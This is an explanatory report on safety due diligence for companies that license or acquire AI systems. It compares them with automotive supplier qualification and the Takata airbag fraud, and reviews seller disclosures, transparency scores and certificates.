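# Safety due diligence when a company licenses or acquires another company's AI system

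## What the buyer gets and what can go wrong

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes before it commits to a deal. Here, the buyer is the company that licenses or acquires an AI system, and the seller is the company that supplies it. Companies now investigate AI systems because many firms that sell an AI product did not build the model inside it. A shop's chatbot, for example, may run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products. If the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the customer complains to the shop. Safety due diligence is the part of the investigation that examines how the system might harm people, how often, and whether the buyer could find out in time.

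A buyer can find out much more about a model if it receives the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model.

### The forms of deal

Under hosted access, the model stays on the seller's or a cloud company's computers, and the buyer sends it requests over the internet. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, for example, business customers received a non-exclusive right to use the service and build it into their own products. They were not allowed to reverse engineer it, and they alone were responsible for judging whether its output was accurate and suited to their purpose. OpenAI could update the service periodically, and a customer could leave on thirty days' notice if an update materially reduced its functionality. Once a year, a customer could ask for an independent auditor's report, but it covered only OpenAI's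 security controls, not how its models behaved. A newer version took effect in January 2026.

A buyer that wants more control can license the weights and run the model itself, or adopt weights that a developer has released openly, as the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek have done. The buyer then decides when its copy changes. Open release also lets users evaluate a model independently, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out. But retraining can remove protections as well as add them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes "white-box" access, meaning the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity, from "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, source code, documentation and logs. A licence to the weights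 gives the buyer white-box access, but the buyer has to negotiate for outside-the-box access separately.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) says buyers like these deals because they can get the people and the technology quickly, without US antitrust review and its waiting periods. Microsoft paid about $650 million in its 2024 deal with Inflection AI, with $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal rights over the mass hiring. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to pay roughly $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers. Later that year, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence to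 the software Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 Poolside staff, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*.

When a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff, the licence may have little to do with using the technology. Hutchinson argues that the fee buys off claims that investors might bring against the start-up's board and founders, and quotes a newspaper report that people working on AI at Google did not know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from the chatbot company Character.AI in a $2.7 billion deal. A buyer has little reason to test a system it never puts into a product. If it does use the system, it has at least hired the people best placed to explain it.

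The start-up keeps its past liabilities on paper, but it may not survive to meet them. Character.AI later went bankrupt, and in December 2026 it reached a deal to sell what remained of its brand and business (Dent, 2026, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*).

In an asset purchase, the buyer acquires particular assets, such as weights, code and data, without acquiring the company. Amazon bought key assets of the start-up Decart in November 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). *AI transactions*, a guide from the law firm Osler (Ip, Oliver and colleagues, 2026), explains that buyers use this structure to isolate a model and its data from old liabilities. However, the parties often have to assign or renegotiate each data licence and each contract for an outside model, and the other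 side of those contracts may have a right to refuse. Service obligations and warranty exposure can also pass to the buyer even when a contract excludes them, according to Mondaq's *Does Structure Follow Substance*.

In a share purchase or merger, the buyer takes over the whole company, and its contracts stay in force along with their restrictions. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks* adds that a buyer who inherits a model trained on contested data may also inherit a significant hidden liability.

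Even a buyer that acquires a whole company may not get everything it needs. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and to hire its chief executive and research leaders. Days later the start-up Cognition AI bought Windsurf's intellectual property, product and brand and took on the remaining staff. In *The company is not the capability*, Obhan and Chimni use the episode to argue that a buyer should identify the people, data and outside models a system depends on before deciding what to buy. For a safety investigation, the people who left matter most because they may be the only ones who know why the system fails where it does.

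The table gives the buyer's usual position once a deal is complete. Until then, even the buyer of an entire company sees only what the seller shows it.

| Form of deal | What the buyer receives | What it can inspect | What it can change | Past liabilities that may come with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | A right to use a model on someone else's computers | Outputs, and documents the seller shares | Its own prompts, settings and filters around the model | The seller normally keeps its own |
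| Licence to the weights | A copy of the weights, on negotiated terms | The weights and the model's internal activity; training data only if the contract adds it | The model, as far as the licence allows | The seller normally keeps its own, but a dispute over training data can affect the model |
| Openly released weights | A copy of the weights, on standard terms | The same, usually with no seller to question | The model, as far as the licence allows | As for a negotiated licence |
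| Licence-and-hire deal | A licence, often non-exclusive, and key staff | Whatever the licence covers, with help from the people who built it | Whatever the licence allows | On paper, the start-up keeps them |
| Asset purchase | Selected assets, such as weights, code and data | Everything it has bought | Everything it has bought, subject to other companies' rights | Those it agrees to take, and sometimes others |
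| Share purchase or merger | The whole company | Everything the company holds | Everything the company controls, within its existing licences | The company's entire past |

### Why an AI system is harder to check than ordinary software

An investigator can't trace a model's results to specific instructions, as a programmer can with an ordinary program's source code, because developers trained the model on data instead of writing out rules. The investigator learns what the model does mainly by running it, and the same request can produce different answers each time. Defects are also harder to repair. *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (Bloomberg, 2026), by three lawyers at Quarles & Brady, observes that software buyers have always assumed they could fix defects after the deal. If the defect comes from a model's training data, the fix may mean retraining the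 whole model, which is technically possible but commercially unrealistic.

A system's behaviour also depends on where the buyer uses it. The seller develops and validates the system for its own customers and data, but the buyer often wants it for new customers, another country or a different kind of decision. Ip and colleagues list biased decisions and unsafe recommendations among the risks that often appear only after such a move. These problems can arise even if nothing was wrong on the day of the deal. The seller's test results, even if honest, may therefore cover a different use from the one the buyer intends.

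A buyer that licenses a hosted model also risks having the seller change or retire it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked hosted models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test a year later. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, the sellers had since retired two, and a third was no longer available by the route Facchini had used. The fourth kept its name but showed a different pattern of bias, with its preference for founders from elite universities down to about four fifths of its earlier size. No seller's contract guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and in the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, the seller gave three months instead of six. A buyer that holds the weights and runs the model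 itself avoids this problem.

A seller of hosted access can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by altering its standing instructions, the filters around it or the rules that route requests between models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model developers and found that seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published evaluation. Buyers of the same model can also get different behaviour from different providers. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts can make such changes detectable. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a tester who records the fingerprint can check later that nothing has changed.

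The evidence is less certain on how far a model's behaviour drifts while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from one hosted model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, but a single failure could be chance, given how much answers vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more worrying comparison of ChatGPT-5 with itself two months apart, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

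### What the seller knows and the buyer does not

Economists call a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad a "market for lemons". Buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, so careful sellers struggle to recover the cost of their care. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI and notes that sellers have an incentive to reveal favourable facts and hide unfavourable ones. In the paper's experiment, participants chose whether to hand tasks to AI systems of mixed quality. Showing them each system's accuracy score, but not a second score for the quality of its data, markedly improved their choices, though the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. The experiment supports the general point that partial information helps buyers, but it is weaker evidence about corporate deals, because the participants were individuals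 playing a game, while a company can ask questions, run tests and bargain.

The seller's advantage over the buyer goes well beyond having the model's weights. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) notes that developers in lawsuits have documentation, records of the system in use, computing power and specialised tools that their opponents lack. A buyer is in much the same position as those opponents before a deal. Regulation has closed only part of the gap. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), companies that build on general-purpose models still get comparatively limited documentation from the developers under the EU's AI Act. The Act leaves the two companies to settle the rest by written agreement. Outside testing only partly makes up for the missing information. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of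 the nine developers they studied had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

The buyer also knows things the seller usually does not, such as who its customers are and what they will ask. Some failures are so rare that neither company has seen one.

### The order of a deal

An acquisition normally starts with a confidentiality agreement, and then the buyer sends questions. Haynes Boone's *Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions* (2026) advises buyers to ask for a full inventory of AI systems, the sources of training data, contracts with outside suppliers and the incident history (the record of harms, failures and security breaches involving a system or its seller). *Digital Diligence*, another legal guide, expects a narrower review for a minority investment than for a full acquisition.

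The buyer may then test the system. Ip and colleagues describe a growing practice of "try before you buy", in which the buyer runs the system in a controlled environment, and they mention buyers who take a licence as a trial before a full acquisition. The Quarles & Brady lawyers report that some buyers now negotiate a right to walk away if a technical audit cannot verify where a model came from. Both accounts come from lawyers describing their own practice, and neither includes figures on how many buyers do these things.

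If the investigation missed something, the buyer's protection comes mainly from two kinds of promise in the signed contract, warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a statement of fact or a promise about the system, and the buyer has a claim if it is breached. Acquisition agreements call these "representations and warranties". OpenAI, for instance, warranted in its May 2025 agreement that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. An indemnity is a promise to pay specified losses that the other party suffers, usually from claims by third parties. OpenAI's indemnity covered claims that its services infringed someone's intellectual property.

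Ownership passes at closing, which may come months after signing if regulators must approve the deal. Katten notes that a seller may retrain its models or alter their safety guardrails in the meantime, so that the buyer receives something other than what it tested. Haynes Boone offers a sample clause that forbids material changes without the buyer's written consent. After closing, the buyer integrates the system with its own products and data, often while the seller keeps parts of it running under a temporary services agreement.

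Smaller deals shorten this process. OpenAI's agreement took effect when a customer clicked "I agree" or accepted an order form, so any questions or tests were up to the buyer. Licence-and-hire deals also have no wait between signing and closing.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose a company licenses a customer-service agent, an AI system that answers customers' questions and acts on their requests. The buyer pays the seller $600,000 a year, and the agent handles 2 million conversations a year. Neither company knows it, but 1 conversation in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, and each failure costs $20,000.

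## How car makers qualify their suppliers

A car maker that buys an airbag or a braking computer is in much the same position as the company licensing the customer-service agent. Nearly every unit will work, a few may fail badly, and another company designed them all. Car makers deal with this through supplier qualification, in which they examine the supplier, the design and the factory before accepting any parts.

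### Choosing a supplier

To qualify, a supplier usually needs a certificate under IATF 16949, the car industry's quality management standard, which covers how a company controls its designs and production and deals with its mistakes. An independent auditor inspects the supplier's factories before granting the certificate and returns regularly afterwards. Many car makers also send their own auditors, who compare what happens on the production line with the supplier's written procedures. The buyer learns from such an audit whether the supplier has a working method for catching defects, but not whether a particular part is safe.

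Electronics and software that could hurt someone by malfunctioning also fall under ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D for the most serious risks. The part that deals with suppliers, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), requires the buyer to evaluate whether a supplier can develop products of comparable complexity and grade, so a good record with window switches would be weak evidence that a supplier can build brakes. Past performance, the results of earlier safety assessments, and the views of the car maker's own quality and logistics departments all count as evidence.

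Buyers of car software can also use Automotive SPICE, a method for rating a supplier's processes. Assessors interview the supplier's staff, inspect their documents and rate each process from 0 (incomplete) to 5 (innovating). The quality centre of the German car industry's association (VDA QMC) published version 4.0, *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model*, in 2023. This version no longer has a process for qualifying suppliers. VDA QMC (2022) had listed that process among eleven to remove, along with those for contract agreements and requests for proposals. Version 4.0 still has a process for monitoring suppliers, in which the buyer and supplier agree what information they will exchange, review the work together regularly, and act when the supplier misses an agreed target.

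### Approving the part

The chosen supplier then works through advanced product quality planning. It starts with the customer's requirements, designs the part and the production line, tries out both, and makes corrections once production has begun. Along the way, engineers list how each part or production step could fail, what the failure would do, and how anyone would notice. They turn the list into a control plan, which sets out what staff will measure on the line, how often, and what they must do when a measurement is out of range.

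The planning leads up to the production part approval process (PPAP), which IATF 16949 makes mandatory, according to Kaizen Institute's *PPAP*. The supplier has to prove that it can make the part consistently on its real production line at the rate it quoted, according to the consultancy Quality-One. Even a perfect workshop prototype can't prove this, so the supplier takes its samples and data from what Quality Training Portal's *Automotive PPAP Packages* calls a significant production run. The PPAP manual, from a US trade body called the Automotive Industry Action Group, sets the default run at one to eight hours of production and at least 300 consecutive parts.

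The supplier's file can have up to 18 elements. 1factory's *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP)* lists design records, failure analyses, the control plan, measured dimensions, laboratory results and a study of the measuring equipment, among others. The file also includes the part submission warrant, a form in which the supplier declares that the parts meet the customer's requirements. Littelfuse, which makes fuses and other electrical components, lets its suppliers ship parts only after one of its engineers has signed the warrant or it has granted an interim approval. It also expects them to apply the same rules to their own suppliers.

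While negotiating the price, the buyer and supplier usually also settle how much of the file the buyer will receive. Rockwell Automation lists five levels for this, with level 3 as the default.

| Level | What the supplier submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | The warrant only |
| 2 | The warrant, sample parts and limited supporting data |
| 3 | The warrant, sample parts and complete supporting data |
| 4 | The warrant and whatever else the customer specifies |
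| 5 | The warrant, with samples and complete data kept at the supplier's site for the customer to review |

Level 3 involves the most paperwork, according to Gore's *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview*, so a higher level does not always mean more. Usage of the levels also varies, so a buyer should specify what it expects. Assembly Magazine, for example, describes level 5 as the one for new products and major changes.

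Approval applies to the part as the supplier made it during the trial run. The supplier must notify the customer, and often seek approval again, before changing the design, the material, a tool, the factory or one of its own suppliers. A tool that has stood idle for a year can also trigger the requirement. The two companies can adjust the work to the size of the change. According to Assembly Magazine, the simplest submission needs only a new warrant, while a significant change to the product and its production line needs a new trial run.

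### Process capability

One element of the file is a study of how reliably the production line stays within the allowed limits. Engineers express the result as an index called Cpk. They take the distance from the average measurement to the nearer limit and divide it by three standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how much the parts vary:

Cpk = (distance from the average to the nearer limit) ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

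Suppose a pin must be 10.00 mm wide, give or take 0.05 mm. The sample pins average 10.01 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. The nearer limit, 10.05 mm, is 0.04 mm from the average. Cpk is that distance divided by three standard deviations, 0.04 ÷ 0.03, or about 1.33. If the widths follow a normal distribution, about 32 pins in a million will be too wide.

iFactory's *PPAP Explained* gives 1.67 as the minimum for approval, so this line would fall short, although a customer can set its own threshold. Resetting the machine so that the average is exactly 10.00 mm would raise Cpk to 0.05 ÷ 0.03, or 1.67, and fewer than one pin in a million would miss the limits. If a worn tool then doubled the standard deviation, Cpk would drop to 0.83 and about 12,000 pins in a million would miss them.

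The index lets engineers estimate a failure rate that is too low to observe directly. A sample of 300 pins will probably contain no bad ones, but each measurement shows how close that pin came to the limit. The estimate holds only while the process stays stable, and it is least certain at the extremes, where engineers have few measurements to confirm the shape of the curve.

### Dividing the safety work

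Some hazards arise where one company's work meets another's. A supplier may build a braking computer exactly to specification while the car maker chooses the sensors that feed it, and each may assume that the other has checked what happens when a sensor fails. ISO 26262 addresses this through a development interface agreement, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines as an agreement between customer and supplier that specifies who is responsible for which activities and what evidence they will exchange. According to slides from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the agreement names a safety manager on each side and lists the activities each company will carry out.

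The customer and supplier must agree on their responsibilities for production, servicing and scrapping as well as development. The same rules apply between the supplier and its subcontractors, and so on down the chain. They do not apply to purchases that give the supplier no responsibility for safety, such as standard components. A new edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot in October 2026.

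A chip maker that sells one processor to dozens of car makers can't plan its safety work around each vehicle. ISO 26262 allows it to build a "safety element out of context", a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and designs to them. The chip maker Renesas develops most of its safety products this way.

Suppose a supplier designs a processor for steering systems and assumes that a separate circuit will detect a frozen processor and restart it within 50 milliseconds. Even if the supplier's analysis is flawless, a car without that circuit could lose its steering, so the buyer has to check every assumption against its own vehicle. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a safety document from the chip maker Microchip, makes this check compulsory. An independent certificate helps with the check but does not replace it. As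 Design & Reuse explains, suppliers analyse the configurations and uses they expect, and the buyer still has to analyse the product in its own intended use.

### The extension to AI

ISO 26262 is about malfunctions. If a model mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow while its chips and code run exactly as designed, that may not count as a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers such wrong outputs as well as design errors and hardware faults. According to the contents of ISO's final draft, a company derives safety requirements for the AI system and manages its datasets from design through to maintenance. It then tests the system in simulation and physically, and assembles the evidence into an argument that no unreasonable risk remains.

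A car maker following ISO/PAS 8800 has to consider how AI outside the vehicle, such as a hosted model that the car queries over the internet, could affect safety. The document does not cover how another company develops that AI.

The rules for vehicles are unsettled. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. In October it registered the first two parts of a full standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026) covers definitions, and the second part (ISO, 2026) covers general requirements. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), a separate project on how to measure AI safety in vehicles, began only in June 2026.

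Automotive SPICE 4.0 covers the supplier's daily work in more detail. It has four machine learning processes, for requirements, architecture, training and testing, and another for managing data. The supplier specifies what its data should contain, such as the mix of weather and road conditions, and takes steps to avoid bias. Before testing, it defines the scenarios, how often each one appears and the expected result for every test case. It must test on held-out data, which nobody has used to build or tune the system. It must also test the model after training and again in the form that will run in the car, because the two versions may differ.

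A preview of version 4.1, VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), keeps these processes with small changes, such as dropping a separate step for setting computing resource targets. In both versions, the pass mark for the AI model comes from the project's own requirements. A high rating is therefore evidence that a supplier tests methodically, but the supplier's model could still miss pedestrians.

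### The Takata airbags

The Japanese company Takata, which by 2015 was the world's second-largest supplier of airbag systems, used false data for years to pass its customers' approval process. In the late 1990s it began developing inflators that used ammonium nitrate, an unstable compound, to fill the airbag with gas. The US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* contains the facts that Takata later admitted. Takata's US subsidiary tested the design first, then parts from the mass-production line, and then samples from regular production. Car makers usually received the results, and they typically required a passing report on the production-line parts before Takata could start supplying inflators.

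From about 2000, Takata knew that some of its airbag inflators did not meet the car makers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. Executives removed or altered the bad results, which they called "XX-ing" the data. In June 2005 one of them wrote that they had no choice but to manipulate the data. Much of the false data concerned the force of the gas that fills the airbag. Too little force leaves the airbag underinflated, and too much can burst the inflator and throw metal into the car. When inflators began to rupture in cars on the road around 2008, the executives kept withholding test results. Senior executives knew about some of the falsification by 2009, but Takata did not discipline anyone until 2015.

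Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in February 2017, and the court sentenced it to pay $1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Under the plea agreement, $850 million would go to car makers, $125 million to injured people and $25 million to the government as a fine. The fine would have been at least $771 million under the sentencing guidelines, but Takata could not afford both that and the compensation. Gardner Business Media's *U.S. Confirms $1 Billion Takata Airbag Settlement* reported that 19 car makers were recalling about 70 million inflators in the United States. JURIST's *Takata company pleads guilty to air bag fraud* (2017) reported 16 deaths by the time of the plea.

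The car makers had asked for relevant evidence, but Takata ran the tests, kept the raw results and wrote the reports. Takata admitted that the car makers would have insisted on a fix or refused to install the airbags if they had seen the true results. They might have discovered the fraud if they had had access to the raw records or had arranged independent tests of inflators from the production line. Even honestly reported approval tests might have missed part of the danger, because they use new inflators, and the US road-safety regulator concluded in 2016 that the propellant degrades over years of heat and moisture.

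The plea agreement required Takata to keep its original test data for at least five years in a form that nobody could alter, and to check its reports against that data periodically. It also had to test parts that were typical of the production line, with no special engineering to improve the results. A buyer of an AI system can similarly ask for the complete logs of the seller's safety tests and for proof that the seller tested the same version it is selling.

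### What carries over to AI systems

A foundation model resembles a safety element out of context, because its developer builds it without knowing the buyer's product. The seller could list the languages, users and kinds of request it had in mind, and any filters it expects the buyer to add. For the customer-service agent, the seller might assume that a person approves every refund above a certain sum. The buyer could then check each assumption against its own plans. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement already left such judgements to customers, and this list would help customers make them.

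An interface agreement would work equally well for AI, since it doesn't depend on the part being mechanical. The two companies could name who reviews serious complaints and who can switch the agent off. Approving the system again after a change would also be useful, and the buyer could match the amount of testing to the change, as car makers do, with a short set of tests for a new filter and the full set for a new model. This works only if the buyer hears about the change in time, which depends on the licence.

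Process capability is much harder to apply to an AI agent. Testers can record whether a conversation ended in a serious failure, but they have no accepted way to measure how close a harmless answer came to being harmful. An engineer might be able to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by measuring 300 pins, but testers lack such measurements, so they can't do the same from 300 good conversations. Pins vary because tools wear and materials differ. Exact copies of a model have identical weights, but their results vary because customers ask different things and the model can answer the same question in different ways. The buyer therefore has to test the agent on a sample of its own customers' requests, and repeat the test as those requests change.

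Most buyers of AI also lack a car maker's bargaining power. A car maker can stop a supplier's shipments by refusing to sign a warrant, and that supplier may have built a production line for it alone. A company that clicks "I agree" has no such power over a developer with thousands of other customers. Sellers of standard parts partly address this problem. Texas Instruments' *Automotive PPAP* describes an online portal where customers can request approval files that follow the industry's common manual. A common format for AI safety files could similarly help small buyers, because a seller could prepare one file for all of them.

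The car industry can afford its checks because a supplier may make the same part for years and spread the cost of approval over millions of units. Hosted models can disappear much sooner, as two of the four in Facchini's audit did. If a buyer took four months to qualify a model that lasted only twelve, approval would take up a third of the model's life. Such a buyer would do better to run a smaller set of automated tests on each new version and keep the slower checks for uses where a failure could injure someone.

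## The documents and certificates a seller provides

Unlike car makers and their suppliers, AI companies have no shared manual that sets out what belongs in an approval file, so the documents a buyer receives depend largely on what it asks for. The seller wrote most of these documents about its own product.

### What buyers are told to ask for

A buyer usually starts with the model card, in which the developer describes what the model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. A system card covers the whole product, including any filters and standing instructions around the model. Many developers publish these cards, and Free Systems' *Model Cards* lets readers compare those from the large laboratories and look for gaps. A buyer can also ask the seller for its test reports, a summary of the training data, certificates from outside auditors, and answers to a questionnaire.

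Many US public agencies use the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* as their questionnaire. San José started the coalition in November 2023, after companies hesitated to tell the city how their products handled privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By August 2025 more than 850 agencies had joined. On the form, a seller describes its training data and states whether it obtained that data legally. It also describes its test data, its current results, the conditions in which the system performs poorly, and the errors the system can make. The questions that matter especially for hosted access are whether the agency can stay on the current model when the seller releases a new one and whether it can read any independent study of the system's accuracy or bias.

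In 2025, the engineering body IEEE published a fuller procedure for governments, the standard IEEE 3119. An agency following it starts by defining the problem it wants to solve, later evaluates the seller and the product separately, and ends by monitoring the contract.

Companies have a voluntary guide from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. If a company's AI supplier looks high-risk, the OECD suggests asking:

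- which standards the supplier has committed to
- which serious harms and risks it has identified, and how it decided which to tackle first
- what it has done or plans to do about them, and how it tracks the results
- whether it helps to put right any harm that occurs

If the supplier won't give enough detail, the OECD recommends consulting academic studies, safety ratings and reports from campaign groups while continuing to press for answers. A company with too many AI systems to examine closely can send a short questionnaire about each one and investigate further only where the answers suggest high risk.

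A buyer that asked only the OECD's questions would learn a lot about the seller's procedures but little about how often the system fails. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch called the guidance useful but criticized it for not identifying the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The GovAI form is more direct because it includes a request for performance figures, but sellers do not always supply them.

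### How sellers filled in the FactSheet

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that sellers had completed by October 2025. It also draws on about 20 hours of interviews with 19 people, nine from sellers and ten from public agencies. The nine from sellers all came from companies with 200 staff or fewer.

Two of the researchers scored the FactSheets independently, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial disclosure, and 3 meant substantive disclosure. They scored each FactSheet on the system's uses and limits, the seller's governance, the training data, and testing. For each subject, they read only the answers most likely to contain the relevant facts, so a seller lost no marks for leaving its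 test results out of an answer about something else.

Sellers did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, 10 scored 2 and 7 scored 3. One seller that scored 1 wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. A seller that scored 2 had trained its permit-review tool on old project files from municipal permitting departments but did not name the municipalities, so a buyer could not tell whether the files resembled its own.

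The answers on testing were no better. In 21 of the 39 FactSheets, the seller gave no performance results, and in 18 of those the seller mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Other sellers gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but did not describe the test. No seller reported results on a publicly available dataset, which would have let a buyer compare products. Some reported business benefits instead. One claimed that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, but a buyer cannot tell from that figure how many of the reports contained errors.

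Even a well-documented overall accuracy figure would not be enough for the company buying the customer-service agent, because it does not separate serious failures from trivial errors. If the agent is right 90% of the time, most of its errors might be trivial, such as giving the wrong opening hours for a shop, but the buyer is worried about the 1 conversation in 10,000 that ends in a serious failure. The buyer would have to ask for the number of serious failures, the number of conversations tested, and the seller's definition of "serious".

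The sellers gave several reasons for holding back. Public records laws can require agencies to release what a company sends them. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of the form, warned sellers that the coalition might publish their answers. One seller feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Sellers particularly wanted to protect their prompts and their methods for adapting models, which they saw as their advantage over rivals. Many had built their products on another company's foundation model and did not know what data that company had used.

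Some sellers also treated the FactSheet as advertising. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and one seller wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Some buyers encouraged this approach. A finance specialist at one agency said they did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem. Both sellers and buyers acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

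Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form is still useful for starting a conversation. For example, one seller wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". An agency could reply by describing its own use and asking for results from a similar one. Another seller said it managed bias through mandatory human review, so an agency could ask who the reviewers are and what they check. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a seller that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a "gotcha". Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to combine the form with independent audits, trial runs and system tests, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone.

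This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mostly from people who had already joined a voluntary disclosure effort, and sellers that avoid such efforts may disclose even less. The researchers had also volunteered with the coalition. They did not compare agencies that asked follow-up questions with agencies that did not, so it is unclear how often following up on a vague answer produces a useful one.

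Unlike a public agency, a private buyer can sign a confidentiality agreement before asking for details. The seller then no longer has to worry that the details will enter public records, and has less reason to worry that competitors will see them. A private buyer can therefore reasonably push harder for test results than an agency can. But a confidentiality agreement does not help if the seller never had the information.

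### What foundation model developers disclose

A seller that built its agent on another company's foundation model can pass on only what that company has told it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each covering something a developer could disclose about its data, its model or how people use the model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The 2025 edition is still the latest. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) used 24 of its indicators in October 2026 to check what developers disclose about the first stage of training.

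In 2025 the index team rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them, which may explain part of the fall. But some developers also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell to 30%, from 74% the year before.

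| Group | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, so a developer can evidently disclose a lot and still compete for corporate customers. Developers that release their models' weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released the weights of their flagship models, but they averaged 30.

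The most important gap for a safety investigation is in testing. Developers usually publish a wide range of test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, a high score may show only that it remembers the answers. A buyer therefore can't assume that a published score comes from questions the model hadn't seen.

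The index measures disclosure, not safety. A developer could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. A low-scoring developer could have a safe model, but a buyer would have to do more work itself to find out. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, likewise argues that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model.

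### What the certificates cover

The agencies that Kuehnert and colleagues studied often relied on certificates as a sign that a seller was well run. An advantage of a certificate is that someone other than the seller has signed it. The two that matter most here are SOC 2, which covers how a company handles data, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how it manages AI.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. An independent accounting firm uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to examine the controls that protect a company's systems and its customers' data. Every report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether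 they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor might check that former employees can no longer open customers' conversation logs.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Its clauses cover leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A certified company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide what to do about them, and review whether its measures work. Auditors from a certification body check that the company has these procedures and follows them.

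Neither standard limits how often a model may give a dangerous answer. An auditor could confirm that the seller of the customer-service agent protects its data, assesses risks on schedule and investigates complaints, without asking the agent any questions. The agent would still fail seriously in about 200 of its 2 million conversations a year. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular use.

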